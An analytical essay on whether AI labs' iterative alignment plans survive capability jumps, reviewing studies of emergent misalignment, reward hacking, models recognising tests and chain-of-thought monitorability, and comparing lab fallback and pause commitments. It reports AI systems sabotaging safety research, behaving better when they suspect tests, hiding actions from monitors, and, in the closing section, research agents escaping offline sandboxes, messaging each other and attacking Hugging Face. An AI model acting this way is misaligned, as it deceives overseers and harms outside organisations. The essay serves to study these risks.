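Only the sudden jump requires capability to grow discontinuously. The other problems can occur however fast capability grows, and Wentworth thinks training hides faults even in weak models.

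A commenter objected that he treats iteration as either working or failing, when training on human feedback fixes some faults and hides others. Suppose a model has 100 faults, testers can see 80 of them, and each round of training removes 90% of the visible faults and 10% of the hidden ones.

| | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 |
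| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The commenter is right that the model is much better than before. But the number of faults the testers find has fallen by 99%, while the total has fallen by 83%, and almost all the remaining faults are ones the testers can't see. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm those faults could do in a stronger model.

Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway for commercial reasons, so safety researchers add little by working on them. He thought iteration alone would almost certainly fail to align AGI. The commenter pointed out that Wentworth relied partly on an argument by Christiano, who thinks the problem is much less severe. Wentworth's examples show that iteration can fail in many ways, but they don't establish how often it does.

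### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make another argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and expand on it in *A Closer Look at Before and After* on the book's website. They divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and the time after. They argue that developers can safely test systems only in the first period, but need methods that will still work in the second.

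Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can seize power to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by first putting him in charge of a town. The townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Giving an AI a fake opportunity to seize power has a similar problem, because an AI that the lab can fool is weaker than one it can't, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one. They conclude that applying any lesson from these tests to a more powerful AI depends on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they gain power.

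Continuity barely weakens this argument. Even if capability rises smoothly towards the point where a takeover would succeed, a lab still can't safely observe a misaligned system that has passed that point. Continuity does weaken the further assumption that the first serious attempt will come from a system able to succeed. The earlier formula shows that a system with little to lose might try long before it is able to succeed.

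Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, but thinks they can learn beforehand by studying weaker examples of the same faults, including the tendency to behave well in order to deceive. He also doubts that systems could conceal their abilities for long, because training favours those that do impressive things. A system that can develop advanced nanotechnology should therefore have predecessors that visibly did something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warning about capabilities, but a weaker reason to expect warning about aims, because a misaligned system can do impressive work for its developers while it waits for a chance to pursue its own aims.

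Christiano accepts that nothing will force developers to use what they learn. They can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not stop them until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't greatly change the scientific one.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, responds to the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects many generations of AI models, each given a little more responsibility than the last, like a person promoted from intern to manager to mayor. For all of them to seem helpful until one became dictator, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks developers are much more likely to see failures that grow in size. He admits that developers might explain those failures away and so miss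 many chances to respond.

In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that even if failures shift gradually from ones that developers survive to ones that kill them, methods still have to work in both cases. That is correct, but it doesn't show that methods will probably fail to carry over, because two situations can have different stakes and still be similar in the ways that determine how a model behaves.

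Another commenter described how warnings could stop early. Suppose that, on the earlier scale of ten points per doubling of inputs, misaligned systems can reliably hide their misalignment above a score of 60, and a takeover becomes possible at 90. Researchers can study only misaligned systems below 60, but their methods have to work for another three doublings. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, since they were bad at hiding.

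Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds. One critic wanted failure rates close to zero on the safety tests labs already run, but said that even this probably wouldn't change their overall view. A near-zero failure rate is a reasonable minimum standard, since a method that fails on weak models is unlikely to work on strong ones. But it is convincing only if the models aren't recognising the tests.

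### Faults that spread from narrow training

Experiments can test parts of these arguments on existing models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. The training did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

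This shows that a narrow fault in training can change a model's behaviour broadly. But GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed almost none of the effect on ordinary questions, so a lab that had tested only that model might have considered the training data fairly harmless. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by using other data, such as bad medical advice. If a small model shows no misalignment, it may therefore be only because the researchers have not yet found the conditions that cause it.

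In both experiments, researchers used training examples that were meant to be harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary development. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where it could cheat in those ways. When the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose sharply on every measure. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of attempts.

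The model's behaviour changed abruptly partway through training, which shows that such changes can happen without a new generation of AI. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversations but left it misaligned in some agentic tasks, so a lab that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The study also supports iteration, because the researchers found the cause and several remedies. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating. But the researchers had made the fault more likely by supplying the documents, and they could easily detect it. They could not show that the same remedy would work on a model that was better at hiding its aims.

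### Models that recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. People scored 0.92. These results show that models could recognise tests when asked, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

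OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

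This is strong evidence that the training carried over to new tasks, at least within the same models. But the trained models also said more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, but the study could not determine how much.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for stronger models. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and recognises a share *s* of them. Then

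misbehaviour when unaware of a test = observed misbehaviour / (1 − *s*)

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If a lab observes misbehaviour in 0.4% of tests and the model recognises 80% of the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of those it doesn't recognise. If a later model has the same score but recognises 98% of tests, that rate is 20%. The lab would see no change between the two models, even though the second is ten times as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

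In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic investigated why and concluded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It could not find a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models, which it suspects is due to improved training. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

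Iteration worked here in that Anthropic learned from the failure and improved its tests. But it learned from harm outside the lab, and the plan relies on finding dangerous faults before they cause harm. The newer tests will probably catch similar behaviour in the next model, though they can't show whether it has a fault that nobody has seen yet.

### How long labs can read a model's reasoning

If behaviour in tests becomes less informative, a lab can still read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps only if the text continues to reveal what the model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for OpenAI with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one AI system tried to work out from a second system's reasoning whether the second had, for example, cheated on a task.

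Most of the frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning made monitoring easier. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make it much harder. But a small model that reasoned for longer to match a larger one's performance was easier to monitor than the larger one. This suggests that larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A lab could choose the smaller model and pay for the extra computation, but competition will often discourage this.

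By September 2026, Pachocki was warning that monitoring written reasoning had become less dependable. If he is right, favourable findings about 2025 models remained a good guide for less than a year. They were accurate about the models OpenAI tested but could not show how later training would change the relationship between a model's written reasoning and what it does.

A decline in monitorability would be particularly serious because researchers use models' written reasoning to interpret many other safety results. Schoen and colleagues, for instance, used it to find out whether a model thought it was being tested. If a stronger model stopped writing such thoughts down, it would seem less aware of being tested, and the lab might mistake this for progress.

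### Using each model to align the next

Labs also hope to use each aligned model to help align the next, though commenters on Google DeepMind's plan disagreed about whether small errors would shrink or accumulate. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *e* be the share of situations in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. If each new model inherits some of these faults and also develops new ones, then

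*e*(next) = *r* · *e*(current) + *n*

Here *r* is the factor by which existing faults grow or shrink from one model to the next, and *n* is the rate of new faults. Suppose *e* starts at 1% and *n* is 0.5 percentage points per model. If *r* is 0.5, because better models help remove half the old faults, *e* stays at 1% indefinitely. If *r* is 1.2, *e* reaches about 19% after ten models. Continuity may help keep *n* small, because each model differs less from the last.

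Christiano's reason to expect *r* to be low is that he thinks AI will be able to suggest research ideas and find problems with them well before it is catastrophically dangerous. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also greatly accelerate alignment research. In his view, faster self-improvement therefore doesn't automatically cause alignment research to fall behind, although he accepts that AI may fail to solve alignment, just as people might.

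In its response to OpenAI, MIRI objects that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe, or how far apart those two levels of capability are. OpenAI itself says its belief that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence is "not yet proven". Continuity gives a lab a better chance of stopping between the two levels, but only if the ability to solve alignment comes first.

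Researchers who worked on the sharp left turn have considered relying on the model itself to preserve its alignment. They would look for a model that has good goals and can reason about them before its capabilities increase rapidly, and then help it keep those goals. They recognise that such a model may be very hard to find and may not be able to reflect on its goals until that increase has begun. A critic added that keeping the same goals isn't enough, because goals that produced good behaviour in a weak system might produce quite different behaviour in a strong one.

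The most direct evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's experiments with automated research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether language models can help align themselves and their successors. In a related study, Anthropic had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments, and they outperformed human researchers.

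In August, Anthropic reported on a broader test, in which Claude tried to correct ten alignment failures in other models, such as deception and excessive flattery. For each failure, Claude found a fix that improved the relevant safety scores without reducing capability. The best fixes also worked on safety tests that Claude had not seen while developing the fixes, and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. At those rates, a model that started out honest in 60% of tests would rise to 94% with Claude's fix and to 68% with the researchers' fix.

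The fixes remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked on. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, training the larger model takes about 22 times as much compute, which is nearly fourteen months of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. This result is the best support in these experiments for the third link, because it comes from testing the same fix on a weaker and a stronger model, over a larger increase in compute than labs once planned to allow between tests.

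But Claude was correcting faults that Anthropic had already identified and could measure. It could try a method, look at the score and try again, which is impossible for a fault that no test reveals. The smaller and larger models were also both weak enough for people to evaluate safely, so the whole study falls in the period that Yudkowsky and Soares call "before".

The automated researchers' own alignment could matter too, especially if a lab uses many of them together. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A lab that aligned a single agent and then built a research team from copies of it could therefore introduce new alignment problems without making the underlying model more capable.

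## Finding what each plan says to do if its assumption fails

If a link in the iterative approach breaks, everything depends on what the lab does next. Five questions show whether a written fallback would be much use at that point:

1. **Trigger.** What observation sets it off, and could an outsider make it too?
2. **Decision.** Who decides that the trigger has occurred, and can anyone overrule them?
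3. **Action.** What does the lab then do or stop doing?
4. **Obligation.** Does anything bind the lab to do it?
5. **Rivals.** Does it still work if other labs carry on?

### Google DeepMind has a branch for a stall but none for a jump

Shah and colleagues give their clearest fallbacks for the paradigm assumption, which they say two events would falsify. The first is that the current paradigm reaches a limit and progress nearly stops before AI can do severe harm. They expect their plan to "fail relatively gracefully" in that case, because the danger would lose its relevance along with much of the research. The second is that developers abandon the paradigm for a new one. Many of the plans would then no longer be appropriate, and the team would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

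Reconsidering the plan is a sensible start, but it does not make anyone safer by itself. Shah and colleagues do not say that the company would stop training the new kind of system while it reconsiders. If the team needed eighteen months to write a new plan and the company trained a new generation every six months, it would build three generations without a suitable plan.

They have no comparable plan for a large jump in capability, beyond the emergency efforts that they consider too expensive as a general strategy. An emergency team would normally start from test results on the previous model and safeguards built for the model the lab had expected, but both might be of little use after a large, general jump.

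The defence against misuse has a similar gap. It assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models that a few companies develop centrally. Shah and colleagues accept that such capabilities might instead come from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. Protecting one component would then no longer block access, because an attacker could rebuild it without the protections.

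Google DeepMind's current Frontier Safety Framework partly makes up for this. It lets the company test more often or move the alarm thresholds when the safety margin looks too narrow, which is the closest the company comes to a written response to a jump. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, when a model sets off an alarm, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. The safety margin would give the company time to write that plan after a moderate step, but if a jump went past the margin, the company would be writing the plan for a dangerous model it had already trained.

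The company used to be more explicit about stopping. In 2024 it wrote that it would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached an alarm threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar rules.

### Who would hear Anthropic's alarm?

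Anthropic has a written fallback for each of its two hardest scenarios. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI. In the near-pessimistic one, AI progress would halt while people worked collectively on safety research.

Anthropic did not name these institutions in 2023. Governments are the obvious candidates, since few others could stop a rival lab. In late 2026, Dario Amodei made a milder appeal, asking Congress to slow frontier development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, adds that President Trump has cited the risk of China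 catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei was not claiming that alignment is impossible. A government might take that claim more seriously, but Anthropic would also be asking for a much larger sacrifice.

The evidence would be hard to produce. Anthropic expects that only work with large models can show convincingly that large models are dangerous, so it might have to build something close to the system it wanted to warn about. The failure of one safety method also wouldn't prove that others would fail. If officials thought there was a 10% chance that alignment is impossible, and that each failure was twice as likely in that case, three independent failures would raise their estimate to 47%, and five to 78%. Labs tend to use related methods, so their failures would not be independent and the estimate would rise more slowly.

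*Core views* also leaves open what Anthropic would stop doing. Amodei partly answered this on 30 November 2026. He wrote that a pause is infeasible and undesirable and that he believes safe AI is possible, but added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes the passage. This is plainer than anything in the 2023 document. However, Anthropic would stop only if its belief changed, and Amodei did not say what would change it, while a company that sells AI has strong reasons to keep believing that AI can be safe.

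### How Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a firmer fallback. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if it scaled faster than it could comply with its own safety procedures. The pledge applied whenever a model reached a capability threshold without the required safeguards in place, even if Anthropic had not decided that alignment was impossible. It would have worked equally well whether capabilities rose gradually or jumped, as long as the tests caught the change.

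Anthropic began to make the pledge conditional in version 2, from October 2024. If a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the overall risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the risk and press the United States government to regulate.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause and others don't, the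 developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

This argument has some force. A lab that falls far behind cannot test its methods on the strongest systems, and its customers may move to a less careful rival. But every lab can make the same argument. Suppose five labs each build a system that has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If four go ahead, the total risk is 34%, and the fifth adds less than seven percentage points. If all five go ahead because each thinks its own contribution is small, the total is 41%.

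The condition also works least well in a close race like the one the labs are in. If three labs are two months apart and each will pause only with a six-month lead, none of them will pause. Oddly, the new rule is most useful when the lab that has it makes a jump, because the jump would give that lab a lead. If a rival jumps ahead, Anthropic has no reason under the rule to slow down.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, also worried in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026) that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that set off an alarm. Continuity makes this more likely, because a lab that takes only moderate steps can find each one acceptable compared with the last, and so accept a total increase in danger that it would have refused all at once.

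Version 3.4 of the policy still relies on Risk Reports, from which outsiders can learn more about the company's reasoning than they can from a threshold. By November, Amodei was asking Congress for a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The company had by then stopped promising to do this alone.

### OpenAI moves from restricting releases to holding back training

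In 2025, OpenAI's fallback for a model too risky to release normally was a restricted release. This protects the public from a model OpenAI has already trained, but it does much less if the model is dangerous during training or internal use. After a jump in capabilities, OpenAI might not know it had such a model until it ran the tests.

The Preparedness Framework covers development too, but only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives who decide whether to delay would therefore also have to explain a delay to investors. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify how much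 assurance the safeguards must give. Without that standard, someone might judge a safeguard sufficient whether it stops nine attacks in ten or 9,999 in 10,000.

OpenAI also may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions would at least make a retreat visible. All three labs have now written that their rivals' actions may affect how cautious they are.

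Pachocki's promise that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" is broader than the framework, since it applies to growth in inputs and does not depend on a model crossing a threshold. But "as needed" is not an observable condition, and Pachocki did not say who would decide. He also wrote that wider measures were necessary, so he evidently did not think this promise was enough.

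OpenAI was more specific about what triggers a pause while a model is running. Under the monitoring rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run a model) that it covers.

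The rule still lets an agent act for up to an hour, and it works only if the monitors detect the activity. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

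OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes closest to a general fallback. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough. A run without such an argument would stop by default.

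According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, such as in training data for other models, so that they could remove its effects.

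Several vetoes are safer than one if the reviewers notice different things. If each of three reviewers has an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. But if all three rely on the same misleading test result, that chance stays near 50%.

A safety case can also depend on the continuity assumption. A developer has to argue that the next stage of training will be safe before seeing the resulting model, and will usually base the argument on its current model. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that they are harder to make rigorous than in aviation because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a model still in training,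 both the system and the context are partly unknown.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extended the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but it is unclear when the group must do so.

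OpenAI's legal obligations are narrower than its promises. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules, and explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and it also covers internal models in some cases, where the risk is that a model escapes oversight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including when the developer fails to follow its own published framework. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

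### The answers side by side

| Fallback | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Is the lab bound? | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind:** progress stalls | Capability stops rising | No decision needed | None; the danger recedes | – | Works if the stall affects everyone |
| Paradigm changes | A new approach replaces the current one | Not stated | Reconsider the plan | No | Rivals may build the new systems first |
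| Large jump | None stated | Not stated | Emergency effort at most | No | No answer |
| Framework alarm | Model reaches an alarm threshold | Company councils | Approve a response plan | Partly, under California law | Covers its own models; the company may adapt to rivals |
| **Anthropic:** pessimistic scenario | Evidence that safety methods cannot work | Anthropic, then governments | Sound the alarm; stop, according to Amodei | No | Only if governments act |
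| Near-pessimistic scenario | Evidence that safety needs far more time | Not stated | Safety research while progress halts | No | Fails without a collective halt |
| Scaling policy since version 3.0 | Serious risk and a significant lead | Anthropic's leaders | Delay development | Partly, under California law | Does not apply in a close race |
| **OpenAI:** restricted release | Risks outweigh benefits | Not stated | Limit users or settings | No | Covers its own model |
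| Critical threshold | Model reaches it | Leadership, with board oversight | Safeguards during development | Partly, under California law | OpenAI may relax its requirements |
| Withheld scaling | "As needed" | Not stated | Stop raising inputs | No | Pachocki wants wider measures |
| Safety case for training | Start of the next stretch of training, or an unanswered alert | Senior staff, each with a veto | Block or pause the run | No | Covers its own training |

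The fallbacks with a clear trigger depend on a test or a monitor, so they respond to a jump only after the lab has built the system, but the fallbacks that could apply earlier depend on someone's judgement. The entries in the last column are weak for all three labs, and since 2025 the labs have increasingly turned to proposals that would bind everyone.

### Slowing everyone down

In July 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the United States government to pace AI development. Pachocki signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic could adopt only the evaluators on its own, and it committed to doing so.

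Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns these ideas into principles for legislation. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, auditors with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

These measures depend on continuity to different degrees. A risk assessment before training has to forecast what the model will be able to do, so a jump in capabilities could make it worthless. Tests after training don't need an accurate forecast, but they come later. Embedded evaluators could help in either case, because they might see a surprise as soon as the lab's staff do.

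The speed limit depends least on continuity. Amodei wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a lab builds each model with the help of the previous one and cannot start until the wait is over, it can build 365 / (building time + waiting time) generations a year, with both times in days.

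| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait reduces a slow lab's pace by less than half, but it reduces runaway progress by nine-tenths. This is a good property for a safety rule because the wait slows a lab most when the lab has the least time to react. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait unilaterally. That wait would still allow 15 generations a year in the fastest case.

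However, the rule does not limit the size of each step. A lab could respond by raising inputs more between generations, and a model that had jumped far ahead would still exist throughout its waiting period. The lab could also keep using older models for research during that period, so the real slowdown would be smaller than the one in the table.

The main objection is competition. Amodei answers it by combining domestic rules with export controls that would deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and remote use of data centres. If the controls work, American labs gain time to be careful, but if they fail, the waiting period would reduce the labs' lead. Other critics think the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

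OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal hours later. They want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with room to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced.

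To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight possibilities. Lower is better.

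Perplexity usually falls smoothly as training grows, which makes it convenient for a schedule of limits. But the limits would be safe only if dangerous abilities rose steadily as perplexity fell, which is another continuity assumption. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also would not have shown the effect of a new harness that changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, because the model was the same. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they are based on its internal code.

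Shared standards could still make it easier for labs to be cautious. OpenAI complains that it has had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A body run by its own members may struggle to punish them. Amodei argues that one company backing out of a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks for mandatory national requirements based on capability.

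OpenAI also says nobody should pursue AI self-improvement without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI would make the decision depend on human control and informed democratic choices. This rules out the most dangerous kind of acceleration, but the company would need to say how much human involvement is enough. A researcher who approves an agent's plan each morning might satisfy the wording while understanding very little of the work.

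### An international halt and the research to end it

Unlike the labs, MIRI assumes that nobody should count on learning from one system how to make the next one safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

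This is the only proposal here that fits the "abstain" cell of the earlier table, where capability can rise suddenly and alignment is intractable. It doesn't depend on a warning, because the halt comes first. But the cap must be below the danger level, which nobody knows and which better algorithms keep lowering. If algorithms halve the necessary computation every eight months, the rate cited earlier, a lab could get the same result with one sixty-fourth of the computation after four years. The cap therefore depends on the ban on research, which is harder to enforce because inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a small group of researchers.

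MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Amodei objects that a pause would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. MIRI includes China in the coalition partly to address the second concern, though the agreement would then depend on two rivals trusting each other's inspections. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing is that people may need powerful aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. This reason is much weaker if a halt stops every developer, so its strength depends on whether some can cheat.

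A halt also needs a way to end, and long-term theoretical research could provide one by explaining how goals form in capable systems and which guarantees would survive a large increase in capability. This theory would help whether or not capability rose smoothly. Google DeepMind supports the research but doesn't make it the main approach, mostly because it may take too long, but also because theorists without strong systems to study may solve the wrong problem. Pachocki thinks theorists will probably need the help of more powerful AI, in which case a halt might remove the tool they need. Even if they don't need it, fifteen years of theory would help only if something kept dangerous systems from appearing during that time.

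## Comparing the written fallbacks with what the labs did in 2026

The iterative approach depends on a lab noticing when something has gone wrong and stopping. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies paused some of their work afterwards. An auditor can compare what the labs did with their written fallbacks, and ask what failed in each case. A model may have been far more capable than its inputs would suggest, alignment that held in earlier models or in ordinary use may not have carried over, or the lab may have made an ordinary security mistake.

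### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models have. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. Agents had first done this two months earlier.

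| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | Agents cause an outage; the security team repairs the service, and tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back in touch with each other |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
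| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI staff therefore saw the behaviour about seven weeks before the alert. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the agents had been exchanging messages. Their repairs happened to delete the messages, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier.

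The company already had tools that would probably have helped. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

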